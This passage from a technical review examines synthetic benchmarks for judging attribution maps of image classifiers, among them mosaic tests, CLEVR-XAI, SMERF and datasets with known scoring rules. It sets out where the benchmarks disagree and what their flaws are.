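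They then asked whether the methods rank in the same order across different mosaics, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. For precision on ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 with cats and cars and 0.71 with ImageNet. On VGG11, a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6. The measures that use negative attribution generally gave more consistent rankings than precision did, which Fresz and colleagues regard as an advantage. Part of this consistency may come from the balance of positive and negative values, because a method that rarely produces negative values gets a high sensitivity in nearly every mosaic, wherever it puts the positive ones.

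### Evidence from other cells

All of these scores are based on the assumption that the evidence for a class lies only in the photographs of that class. In a typical convolutional network, however, any cell can raise the score of any class, because the filters process the entire grid, the classifier scores every position of the resulting feature map, and the network averages these scores into one score per class. If a photograph of an iguana raises the "peacock" score, a faithful map for "peacock" should highlight the iguana cell, but the benchmark will count that as an error.

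Arias-Duart and colleagues found this case in some mosaics of peacocks and common iguanas, where part of Grad-CAM's attribution for "peacock" fell on the round shield below the iguana's ear, which resembles the eye spots on a peacock's feathers. One of these mosaics scored 0.49, while another, where the shield was hardly visible, scored 0.82. They also describe a related problem, in which a photograph of the target class lacks the expected evidence. For example, a network that recognised classrooms by their tables had trouble with a classroom that had none.

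Their procedure uses such cases to help a person spot unwanted shortcuts in the network. It finds the pairs of classes with the lowest mean Focus and shows the person the best and worst mosaics of each pair. One remedy would be to add training images of iguanas with a visible shield. But this procedure treats a low score as a fault of the network, while the ranking of methods treats it as a fault of the method, and the score alone is not enough to tell which is correct. One could check directly by covering the shield and seeing whether the network's score for "peacock" falls.

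Choosing confidently classified photographs reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with two dogs of different breeds, both of which the network classifies correctly on their own. In the grid, the second dog still raises the score for the first dog's breed. This can happen because a classifier's confidence in a class depends on how that class's score compares with the others. Suppose a photograph of breed B gets a raw score of 20 for B, 14 for A and about 0 for everything else. Softmax, the usual conversion to probabilities, gives B 99.8%, although the photograph also contains a lot of evidence for A.

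This photograph could share a 2×2 grid with a photograph of a dog of breed A that has a raw score of 20 for A, and with two photographs that score 0 for A. If the network averages the four cells, a map that divides the credit exactly as the network does puts 20/34 of it, or 0.59, on the dog of breed A. That map explains the network perfectly, but it would get a worse score than a map that wrongly ignored the second dog.

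Fresz and colleagues accept that their assumption probably fails for the mountain dogs. They recommend reading the scores together with the network's accuracy, since a low score can come from a poor map of a good network or from a map that faithfully shows a poor network's behavior. This helps when the network is plainly bad at the task, but not with the two dogs, which the network tells apart easily.

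### Cutting the connections between cells

Rao and colleagues responded by changing the network so that each output depends on only one cell. In their DiFull setting (for "fully disconnect"), each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and gets its own copy of the classifier. This is equivalent to setting a filter's weights to zero wherever it would overlap with a neighbouring photograph. For the top left cell's output, any attribution outside that cell is therefore wrong, whatever the other photographs show.

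DiPart only partly disconnects the cells. The whole grid passes through the convolutional layers, but each copy of the classifier uses only the feature positions centred over its own cell. Filters near the border also cover some pixels of the next photograph, so a narrow strip of it can still influence the output. Rao and colleagues consider this setting more natural than DiFull, and the two give very similar results.

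The evaluation used 2×2 grids of ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 0.99 confidence, and 2,000 maps per method in each setting. For DiFull and DiPart, the top left and bottom right cells showed the same class. A method that highlights everything typical of that class will mark both cells, although only the top left photograph can affect the output being explained.

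Grad-CAM made this mistake because it gives each filter a single weight for the entire grid. When a filter that responds to butterflies gets a positive weight because of the butterfly at the top left, Grad-CAM also highlights the butterfly at the bottom right. If the filter responds equally strongly to both, half of the attribution is in the wrong cell. Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average the gradients, avoided the error.

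The altered network may have created the failure. In a network that averages its feature map before classifying, the gradient in the last convolutional layer is the same at every position, so a single weight per filter loses no information. In the extended version of the study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) argue that the failure could matter in practice when a network learns to rely on one fixed region of the image. Benchmarks with a location cue, where the same shape counts in one place and not in another, can produce such networks.

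The gradient methods, by contrast, were almost perfect on DiFull. They achieve this almost automatically, because a pixel with no connection to the output has a gradient of exactly zero. A method that assigned random scores to the connected pixels and zero to the others would also get a perfect score. Rao and colleagues therefore describe a good result on DiFull as necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful.

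Layer-wise relevance propagation can fail the test after a change that leaves the network's outputs intact. Rao and colleagues added a layer before the classifier with two extra neurons. Both collect the activity of all the disconnected cells, one with a positive sign and the other with a negative sign, and both feed into the classifier with the same weight, so their contributions cancel. A common version of the method passes credit back only along positive contributions, so it ignores the negative neuron and gives most of the credit to the positive one. This moves nearly all the attribution to cells that have no influence on the output. Nobody would build such a network for ordinary use, but the example proves that this version's maps depend on how a network computes its outputs as well as on the outputs themselves.

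### Comparing methods at the same layer

Another weakness of the rankings from Focus is that they compare methods that explain different parts of the network. Grad-CAM normally explains only the short path from the high-level features of the last convolutional layer to the output, while Integrated Gradients normally explains the whole network down to the pixels. In the same experiments, Rao and colleagues therefore applied each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer, and enlarged the coarser maps to the size of the image.

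At the input, the positive attribution of the gradient methods was almost as likely to lie outside the target cell as inside it. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM localised very badly at early layers. The 2022 study used two networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, and the 2023 version found the same pattern in seven. Much of Grad-CAM's lead in the 2021 Focus results is therefore probably due to the layer at which the attributions were computed.

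Layer-wise relevance propagation was the exception. It scored highly at every depth, but only with suitable settings. One parameter controls how much extra weight positive contributions get on the way back through the network. With little or no extra weight, the method localised poorly at the input. Rao and colleagues suspect that the successful settings mostly preserve the last layer's good localisation but ignore negative contributions in between.

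The poor results at the input also depend on discarding negative scores before summing the rest. Suppose each pair of neighbouring pixels has the scores +5 and −4 in the target cell and +5 and −5 in the other cells. The positive scores are the same in every cell, so the map is at chance level. Averaging each pair first gives +0.5 in the target cell and 0 in the others, and the map scores 1. Rao and colleagues similarly blurred the maps. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients at the input then localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores on individual grids rose from 0.34 to 0.80.

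The blur that improved the maps most was 257 pixels wide, wider than a whole photograph (224 pixels), so the blurred map can show which photograph is the right one but few details within it. Blurring the gradient multiplied by the input helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet18, and it stopped helping on VGG11 when Rao and colleagues added batch normalisation, a standard step that recentres the activity between layers.

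### Inside the cells and across their borders

None of these designs tests where the attribution lies within a cell. A map that highlights the grass beside a goldfinch scores the same as one that highlights the bird. Arias-Duart and colleagues intended this, since a network may well recognise a class by its surroundings. But the mosaic can't show whether the network used the grass. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method could get a perfect score by marking a single pixel. That pixel has to be in a target cell, though. A method that always marked the same pixel would score 1 on half of the Focus mosaics and 0 on the rest.

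The argument for using mosaics instead of blanking out pixels is that the network receives only natural image content. Arias-Duart and colleagues argue that each quadrant is an undisturbed photograph and that only the pixels along the borders, with the few activations they cause, are unlike the training data. This is true of the early layers, where each filter covers a small area, but it is less convincing for the classifier. In Rao and colleagues' version of the grid game, the classifier slides over the joint feature map. For a grid of $n \times n$ photographs with $d \times d$ features each, it processes $((n-1)d+1)^2$ windows. A VGG network has $d = 7$, so a 2×2 grid gives 64 windows, only four of which lie within a single photograph. The other 60 contain pieces of two or four photographs, a combination absent from the training data.

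The sharp borders also affect the maps. An occlusion method slides a grey patch over the image and records the drop in the class score. When the patch crosses a border, it covers parts of two cells. The method's localisation on DiFull was slightly worse at deep layers, where the patch is large compared with the feature map. Blurring and enlarging a coarse map also push attribution across the border. These errors lower the localisation score by an amount that depends on resolution, and would not occur in a single photograph.

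The choice of photographs also limits the results. The grid game leaves out images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, which are often the ones people most want explained. Focus has no such filter, so its scores partly reflect the network's accuracy. In its ImageNet comparison, AlexNet had an accuracy of only 36%.

### Existing networks and vision transformers

Mosaics have the practical advantage of working with the user's own photographs and network. In the review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the five mosaic designs are the only ones that people can apply to data of their choice. Neither the grid game nor Focus requires retraining for the test. DiFull and DiPart also keep the trained weights, but they reconnect the last part of the network, so their results apply to an altered version of it.

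The network must accept images larger than those it was trained on. Older architectures such as AlexNet and VGG16 originally took only 224×224 pixels, but current versions can process a mosaic because they include a layer that shrinks the feature map to the required size.

The experiments described here all used convolutional networks, and Rao and colleagues left vision transformers to future work. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with all the others, usually from the first layer on. Evidence can therefore cross cell borders much earlier than in a convolutional network, and a DiPart classifier restricted to the patches of one cell would still receive information from the whole grid. DiFull would keep the photographs apart by processing them one at a time. Many vision transformers also learn a code for each patch position at a fixed image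 size. To use a larger mosaic, the tester has to stretch these codes or shrink the photographs, and either change could alter what the network recognises before any attribution method is applied.

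## Objects scattered at random: CLEVR-XAI, SMERF and shapes on crowded scenes

A mosaic can test whether a map highlights the right photograph, but not whether it highlights the right object within it. That requires a mask outlining each object, which can be generated automatically when a computer draws the scene. CLEVR-XAI, SMERF and a set of shapes from 2026 all scatter objects at random. They differ in how they justify the claim that the network relies on the object inside the mask.

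### From a question to a mask in CLEVR-XAI

CLEVR is a collection of rendered 3D scenes with questions about them, made to test visual reasoning. Arras and colleagues trained a network on its roughly 700,000 training questions and used the same generator to make 10,000 new images for testing attribution maps. Each image has 3 to 10 objects placed at random on a grey floor, often partly hiding one another. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours.

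One example question on the dataset's page, *CLEVR-XAI*, is what the small yellow sphere is made of, and the answer is metal. The generator stores each question as a short program and runs it on a list of the objects in the scene. For this question, the program filters the objects by size, then colour, then shape, checks that exactly one remains and returns its material. That object is the evaluation element. To get its outline, Arras and colleagues rendered every scene a second time with the lights off and each object in its own flat colour. The pixels in the colour assigned to the sphere form the ground-truth mask.

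There are 39,761 of these simple questions, about four per image. At the network's resolution of 128×128 pixels, the target covers 428 pixels on average, or 2.6% of the image. Small targets average 189 pixels and large ones 679, but a half-hidden one can cover as few as 40. A uniform map would therefore have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. Spreading attribution evenly over all the objects, as a good edge filter might, would raise this to about 0.16, and a map has to change with the question to do better on average.

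### Questions that involve several objects

The other 100,000 questions involve comparing objects, counting them or working out their relative positions, and their programs have up to 24 steps. For many of these questions, it isn't obvious which objects belong in the mask.

Another question on the dataset's page asks whether anything else is the same size as the shiny sphere. In the scene that Arras and colleagues use to illustrate this kind of program, the shiny sphere is small and brown. A grey cube, a purple cylinder and a cyan cube are also small, so the answer is yes. The program first keeps the shiny objects, which include a large purple cylinder, then picks out the sphere and looks for other objects of its size. Arras and colleagues define four masks, each of which contains the one before it:

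| Mask | Rule | Objects in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Objects that the program must single out | The brown sphere |
| Unique First-non-empty | The same, plus the last set of objects that the program finds before it answers | The sphere and the three other small objects |
| Union | Every object that any step after the first returns | The same four and the large purple cylinder |
| All Objects | Everything in the scene | Everything in the scene |

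None of these masks necessarily matches the objects a network uses. The answer is yes if there is at least one small object besides the sphere, so a network could stop at the grey cube. If a correct map then divided its attribution equally between the sphere and the grey cube, its mass accuracy would be 0.5 on the Unique mask and 1 on the next mask. But a map that wrongly marked the cyan cube instead of the grey one would also score 1 on that next mask. The Union mask is defensible because a network may have to inspect the large cylinder to rule it out as the shiny sphere.

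About 10,000 questions have no Unique mask because their programs never single out one object, for example when they collect all the objects that satisfy either of two descriptions. Arras and colleagues also leave out questions about whether an object exists when the answer is no, because an absent object has no pixels to highlight.

### The scores on CLEVR-XAI

The network is a Relation Network, which combines features from pairs of image positions with an encoding of the question. It answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly and 93.3% of the complex ones. Its accuracy falls as low as 72.2% on some types of counting question, so Arras and colleagues exclude counting questions from the comparison of maps.

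They tested ten methods, counting Excitation Backprop, which follows only positive contributions, as a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet discard negative signals as they pass the gradient back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The table gives mean scores for correctly answered simple questions, from results published in a journal in 2022. "Large targets" cover more than 1,000 pixels.

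| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass, large targets | Mass, all objects as mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
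| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Grad-CAM, which won most of the Focus comparisons on mosaics, comes last here, partly because its resolution is low. The network's last convolutional layer has only 7×7 positions, each covering about 18×18 pixels. Even if the only active position lay over an average small target, smoothly enlarging the map would leave less than 0.4 of the attribution on the target. Mosaic cells are far larger, so the same blur matters little there. But resolution can't explain everything, since a coarse map could score around 0.9 on the large targets and Grad-CAM averaged 0.29. Arras and colleagues attribute the poor result to averaging gradients over positions, which dilutes the information. This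 explanation fits the network, whose response to a feature can depend on where the feature is and what it's paired with.

Scores also depend on the target's size and the network's confidence. The plain gradient's score rose from 0.49 to 0.82 on large targets. The score for layer-wise relevance propagation rose from 0.85 to 0.90 when the network assigned its answer a probability above 0.99999. Arras and colleagues suggest that a less confident network may rely on several objects, in which case even a perfect map would score below 1.

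These are best-case scores, because Arras and colleagues chose for each method the settings and the way of merging colour channels that did best on the benchmark itself. Integrated Gradients reached 0.71 with a baseline of the average colour, but only 0.27 with the usual black one. The method multiplies by the difference between image and baseline, so a baseline close to the grey of the floor gives the floor almost no attribution, whatever the network does. The plain background therefore partly explains its 0.97 on the mask of all objects. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy with the settings that its inventors recommend. Wojciech Samek, who helped build CLEVR-XAI, also helped invent the winning method, which is a possible conflict of interest. He said in BIFOLD's *Benchmarking neural network explanations* that he was "extremely happy" with the method's result. The dataset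 is public, so others can repeat the test.

For complex questions, the choice of mask affects how the methods compare as well as their scores. The areas below are averages over all questions with each mask. The mass accuracies cover only correctly answered questions and exclude counting questions.

| Mask | Objects | Share of image | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
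|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 2.0 | 5% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Unique First-non-empty | 2.5 | 6% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Union | 4.8 | 12% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| All Objects | 6.5 | 16% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.34 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation scores 0.15 higher than Integrated Gradients on the narrowest mask but only 0.04 higher on the Union mask. Integrated Gradients evidently puts more attribution on objects that the program handles before reaching the answer. Whether this is correct depends on whether the network uses those objects, which can't be determined from the program because it describes how the generator found the answer. Arras and colleagues note that the order of the methods stays largely the same across the masks, which makes the broad ranking more believable than the size of any gap.

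A good map can fail the test when the network's answer is wrong, as with the misclassified 7 in Decoy MNIST. The network answered brown when asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, and all the maps had a mass accuracy of 0.0 on the ball. Arras and colleagues thought it was obvious that the network had looked at a small brown cylinder instead. In another scene, the network answered brown for a small red ball, but layer-wise relevance propagation put 0.88 of its attribution on the ball, which suggests that the network found the right object but got its colour wrong.

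### SMERF: choosing the rule and checking it

Arras and colleagues assume that a network with high accuracy uses the target. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built SMERF to control and check what the network uses. Each image is 64×64 pixels and shows up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10×10 pixels and a small box of 4×4. The program places the objects at random in each image, but the boxes must not overlap the letter or each other. If we ignore that restriction, the best map that doesn't depend on the input would put only about 3% of its attribution on the large box.

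The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which makes twelve combinations. Kim and colleagues call each combination a bucket. They label the buckets according to a chosen rule and train a convolutional network on thousands of images from each bucket. They then measure its accuracy separately on new images from each one. Some buckets differ in only one object, so comparing them shows whether adding that object changes the network's answer. A network that used the letter when it should use the box would fail in some bucket, even if its overall accuracy was high.

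There are seven rules. In the simplest, the output is 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. The network got every test image right in all twelve buckets, so neither the letter nor the small box changed its answer. A rule that Kim and colleagues call Complex-CR2 makes the relevant object depend on what else is in the image:

| Image | Output | Objects that a map should highlight |
|---|---|---|
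| Both boxes | 1 | Both boxes |
| Large box without the small one | 0 | The large box |
| No large box, letter A | 0 | The letter |
| No large box, letter B | 1 | The letter |

The network for this rule was right at least 91% of the time in each bucket.

Kim and colleagues score a map by relevance mass accuracy on the relevant objects, and also compute the share of attribution on the irrelevant ones. A map succeeds if the relevant objects get more than half of the total. On the simple box rule, most methods succeeded on average, including Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation did not. Adding a letter to the image lowered the share on the box for every method, although the letter did not influence the output. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation still placed more than half of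 its attribution on the box in its worst bucket.

On Complex-CR2, most methods succeeded when only the small box appeared with the letter, a case where the letter determines the label. All of them clearly failed when the large box was present, with or without the small one. Thirteen of 15 methods and variants did worst when the large box appeared with a letter B, where most of them put more attribution on the letter than on the box. Across all the rules, Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object in the image, so a user couldn't have told from its maps which rule the network followed.

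Some of these failures depend on what counts as relevant. Take a network that follows Complex-CR2 exactly and an image with the large box and a B. The output is 0, and it stays 0 if the B becomes an A, which is why Kim and colleagues call the letter irrelevant. Without the box, though, the B would have produced a 1. Shapley values average over such alternatives. Suppose the network outputs 0 for an empty image, a case that the rule leaves undefined:

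- Adding the B changes the output by +1 if the image is empty and by 0 if the box is there, so the letter's value is +0.5.
- Adding the box changes the output by 0 if the image is empty and by −1 if the B is there, so the box's value is −0.5.

The letter and the box get equal magnitudes, and an exact Shapley map would just miss the threshold. If the network instead outputs 1 for the empty image, the letter gets 0, the box gets −1 and the same method scores perfectly. The score therefore depends on the network's output for an image that was not in the training data. This doesn't explain the drop on the simple rule, where the letter makes no difference whether or not the box is present.

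The black background also helps some methods. Black pixels have the value 0, so the gradient multiplied by the input is always 0 there, while the plain gradient can be large anywhere. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, no method came near the threshold in its worst bucket, even on the simple rules. They conclude that scores on the plain images are roughly an upper bound on scores in practice. The gap between simple and complex rules also appeared with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16.

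### Shapes on *Where's Waldo?* scenes

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues built a dataset of shapes on crowded backgrounds for *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (May 2026). Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, filled or empty, on a page from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, which pack hundreds of tiny figures into one scene. The six kinds of shape are the classes. Each shape has a random colour, rotation, size and position. The backgrounds for all six classes come from the same distribution, and the test backgrounds don't occur in training. Four networks, two of them from after 2020, reached about 99% accuracy on the test images. Since no background predicts a class, Domeniconi and colleagues treat any attribution on the background as an error.

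They included very small shapes specifically to challenge methods that produce coarse blobs. However, they used the dataset to rank evaluation measures rather than attribution methods, and they give no scores by object size. They computed maps with ten methods, measured how similar each map was to the mask, and asked which of the measures that need no mask agreed best with this similarity. The best was their own ARCC, which combines three things:

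- how much more the network's confidence falls when the most important pixels are removed than when the least important ones are
- how compact the map is
- how stable the map is when the tester recomputes it on the image masked by the map itself.

Average Drop, a popular measure computed by showing the network only the highlighted parts of an image, agreed least. Domeniconi and colleagues note that a map with the maximum value everywhere gets a perfect Average Drop because it hides none of the image.

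The same work proposes RefineCAM, which sharpens maps by multiplying a detailed map from an early layer by the coarser maps from all later layers. The reported test uses 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ARCC, not the shapes and their masks. On the network ResNet18, the ARCC of Grad-CAM++ rose from 0.37 to 0.51. On Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, four of the five methods got worse. Multiplying maps also tends to make them more compact, which raises ARCC, so some of the gain on ResNet18 may be automatic. One would expect RefineCAM to help most with small shapes, but whether it finds them better is still an open question that could be tested on the dataset.

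The similarity that Domeniconi and colleagues use is the cosine between map and mask, and it treats small objects and partial evidence in its own way. For a mask of $K$ pixels in an image of $N$ pixels, a uniform map has a cosine of $\sqrt{K/N}$. That is 0.5 for a shape that fills a quarter of the image and 0.1 for one that fills 1%, so an average over sizes mixes very different chance levels. A map that spreads its attribution evenly over $m$ pixels of the mask and puts nothing elsewhere gets

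$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{K}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{K}}$$

If a network recognises a triangle by one corner that makes up a ninth of its area, a map that highlights only that corner scores 0.33, although its mass accuracy would be 1.

### Whether the network uses the whole object and nothing else

All three datasets rely on the argument from high accuracy to use of the object, and random placement strengthens it. As long as the positions follow the same distribution for every class, the network can't use a location cue. (CLEVR-XAI's spatial questions are a partial exception. An object's place in the image says little, but whether it stands to the left of the cube may be the whole answer.)

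Kim and colleagues' check establishes that the box matters, but not which of its 100 pixels the network uses. A 5×5 patch of solid white fits inside SMERF's large box but not inside the small one. If the strokes of the letters are thinner than five pixels, a network could detect the large box from any such patch, without using the rest of the box.

The network may also use information outside the object. Arras and colleagues leave shadows out of their masks but acknowledge that the network could use them to answer questions about shape. They partly address this with questions about colour, since an object's colour can only be seen on the object. The mass accuracy of layer-wise relevance propagation was 0.87 for these questions and 0.85 for all simple questions, and the other leading methods also changed by 0.02 or less. They take this as evidence that the network focuses on the target whatever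 the question. But the evidence comes from the same maps that the benchmark is meant to grade, and a method that missed the use of shadows would produce the same result. Rendering the scenes again without shadows and counting the changed answers would be a more independent check.

The empty shapes on the *Where's Waldo?* pages raise the same problem. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, a network has to detect that the inside is empty. If the mask covers only the outline, attribution on the inside counts as an error even though the inside distinguishes the two classes. Random backgrounds guarantee that the scenery alone doesn't predict the class, but the network may still need the pixels next to the shape.

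One response is to build the network as well as the images. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models, because a ground truth derived from the data is trustworthy only for a model whose workings are known. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027; presented at a conference in August 2026) applies the idea to images, using convolutional networks and vision transformers constructed by design. Tested against an exact ground truth, the attribution methods highlighted all instances of a concept when only some contributed to the output, which resembles the problem of unwanted letters in SMERF. They also failed to explain outputs that depended on the absence of a feature, and CLEVR-XAI and SMERF don't score such cases.

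The drawback is that a handcrafted network may not resemble a trained one. For trained networks, *Feature salience* (2026) suggests that high scores on scattered objects may be misleading. It adds watermarks to photographs or changes their lightness, sometimes so that the change predicts the class and sometimes not, and concludes that attributions follow how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is. A lone white box on black is both conspicuous and informative, so a method that merely finds conspicuous things passes. Moving the box around doesn't make the test harder for such a method, but adding irrelevant objects that look just as striking, like SMERF's letters or the other objects in a CLEVR scene, makes it much harder.

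## Random positions with a known scoring rule

In CLEVR-XAI and SMERF, a map scores well if it highlights the right objects. In some other synthetic datasets, the answer depends on how many shapes an image contains or how much area they cover. Every shape then contributes evidence for or against the answer, so a correct map has to show the sign or size of each shape's importance as well as its location.

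### Circles against squares

In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) test the explanation methods that geoscientists use on networks that detect patterns such as clouds and weather fronts. Each image has 65×65 pixels with values of 0 or 1. The pixels with the value 1 form circular and square frames, which vary randomly in number, size and position but never overlap. The network classifies each image by which kind of frame covers more pixels.

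The scoring rule is a sum over the pixels:

$$Y = \sum_i c_i, \qquad c_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if pixel } i \text{ belongs to a square frame} \\ -1 & \text{if it belongs to a circular frame} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The answer is "square" if $Y$ is positive and "circle" if it is negative. One test image has two square frames with 270 pixels in total and a circular frame with 180, so $Y = 90$. A correct map for "square" is positive on the 270 pixels, negative on the 180 and zero elsewhere. A correct map for "circle" has the opposite signs.

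These signs are valid only relative to a blank image. Giving every pixel of a frame the same importance is also a simplification, because a pixel on its own is neither square nor circular. Removing one pixel from a square frame reduces its area by one pixel, but removing half the frame could leave something the network no longer recognises as a square.

Mamalakis and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 450,000 images so that it would learn the rule almost perfectly. The network classified slightly more than 99% of 50,000 test images correctly. They then compared each map with the signed ground truth, and the table gives the approximate correlations for their example images. Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values by passing them back through the network layer by layer, and PatternAttribution is designed to separate the signal in each layer's input from distracting information.

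| Method | Correlation with the signed ground truth | Separates positive from negative |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, composite | 0.8–0.9 | Yes |
| The same, spread evenly in the lowest layers | 0.7 | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input, Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 | Yes |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 | No |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, positive contributions only | 0.1–0.2 | No |

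The composite version follows only positive contributions in the convolutional layers but both positive and negative ones in the fully connected layers. It also had the highest correlation across many other images, and the positive-only version had the lowest. Mamalakis and colleagues don't consider the plain gradient and SmoothGrad directly comparable with this ground truth, because these methods measure how sensitive the output is to a pixel rather than how much the pixel contributed.

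The positive-only version goes wrong in a predictable way. Each neuron passes its relevance $R_j$ to the neurons below it in proportion to their positive contributions $z^+_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_k z^+_{kj}} R_j$$

The fraction can't be negative, so every pixel gets the sign of the class score the calculation starts from. All three frames were positive in the map for the correct class. In another image, the rejected class had a negative score, and all the frames in the map for that class were negative.

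This version may have highlighted the right pixels despite its low correlation. If a map gives all 450 frame pixels in the example the same positive score and everything else 0, its correlation with the signed ground truth is only 0.19, but its relevance mass accuracy on a mask of all the frames is 1. Excitation Backprop, which also follows only positive contributions, came second on CLEVR-XAI, where a map didn't have to show which objects counted against the answer.

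Signs also make the test harder for a map that ignores the image. Let $p^+_d$ be the probability that pixel $d$ supports the class in question, and $p^-_d$ the probability that it counts against it. If a fixed map $a$ is multiplied pixel by pixel with the signed ground truth, the expected total is

$$\sum_d a_d\,(p^+_d - p^-_d)$$

A fixed map for the "square" class has no advantage if circular and square frames are equally likely to cover each pixel, even if the map favours the centre. It does have some advantage if the tester always explains the winning class, since that class's frames cover more pixels.

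### Images in which zero matters

As in SMERF, the background pixels have the value 0, so gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a blank baseline automatically give them no attribution. To test how much this matters, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer of the trained network to compensate. The frames now had the value 0 and the background −1, but the network's predictions stayed the same.

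Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and most versions of layer-wise relevance propagation now gave the body of the frames no attribution, and most of these methods marked only the perimeter. Deep SHAP, PatternAttribution and the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that spreads relevance evenly in the lowest layers gave much the same maps as before. A new network trained on the shifted images gave very similar results.

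The error in Integrated Gradients comes from its baseline. With a baseline of −1 everywhere, the method would return its original map, because the adjusted network computes the same values along the shifted path. In a simpler example of the problem from Mamalakis and colleagues, a network adds up the cosines of its inputs. An input of 0 contributes $\cos(0) = 1$ to the total, but gradient × input assigns it an attribution of 0.

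They also applied the methods to a network that counts atmospheric rivers, long bands of water vapour, in climate simulations. This network was nearly twice as deep and had an accuracy of 62%. Maps from the gradient, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were too noisy to interpret. The noise therefore also occurs on climate data, but these images have no ground truth, so the test can't establish which of the clearer maps is right.

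### From counts to weights

The frames task checks the sign of a pixel's importance, but every frame pixel has the same magnitude. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, wanted magnitudes that differ between shapes. They count how often each pattern appears in an image, multiply each count by a weight chosen in advance and add the results:

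$$F(I) = \sum_i w_i\, g(p_i, I)$$

Here $g(p_i, I)$ is the number of times pattern $p_i$ appears in image $I$, and the weight $w_i$ is the pattern's importance. A network learns to predict $F$, and the weights and positions of the shapes give a ground truth for each pixel.

Suppose an image contains one circle of 100 pixels with a weight of 0.75 and one square of 300 pixels with a weight of 0.25. The target is $0.75 + 0.25 = 1$. There are two ways to turn the weights into a map. One gives every pixel the weight of its shape, and the other divides each shape's weight among its pixels.

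| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 100 | 300 |
| Contribution to the target | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Share of the map if every pixel gets the full weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of the map if the pixels divide the weight | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The second map matches the target, which counts shapes regardless of their size. In the first map, a large square can outweigh a small circle that affects the target three times as much.

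In their first datasets, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used 128×128-pixel images with up to two circles, two squares and two crosses of random size and position. A second version contains only circles, in three shades. They tried three scoring functions: a weighted sum of the counts, a version that first applies a sine function to each count, and a yes-or-no rule for classification. The weights are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18.

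With the sine curve, the weights are a poor guide to how much individual shapes matter. If each count is divided by its maximum of two, the first circle raises the circle term from 0 to 0.71, but the second adds only 0.29. In an image with two circles of weight 0.55 and one square of weight 0.27, removing a circle lowers the target by $0.55 \times 0.29 = 0.16$, while removing the square lowers it by $0.27 \times 0.71 = 0.19$. By this test, the square matters more than either circle, although its weight is about half as large.

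Miró-Nicolau and colleagues checked their ground truth by comparing it with maps from LIME. An image contains at most six shapes, so they could replace LIME's random sampling with all 64 combinations of hidden and visible shapes. They applied LIME first to the functions themselves and then to networks trained to imitate them. The earth mover's distance between LIME's maps and the ground truth was below 0.09 in every case, compared with 0.29 to 0.87 when LIME used the fewest samples. This agreement is encouraging, but LIME is one of the methods that the datasets are meant to test. Hiding whole shapes also makes the task much easier, since LIME doesn't have to find them.

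### Thirteen methods on textured backgrounds

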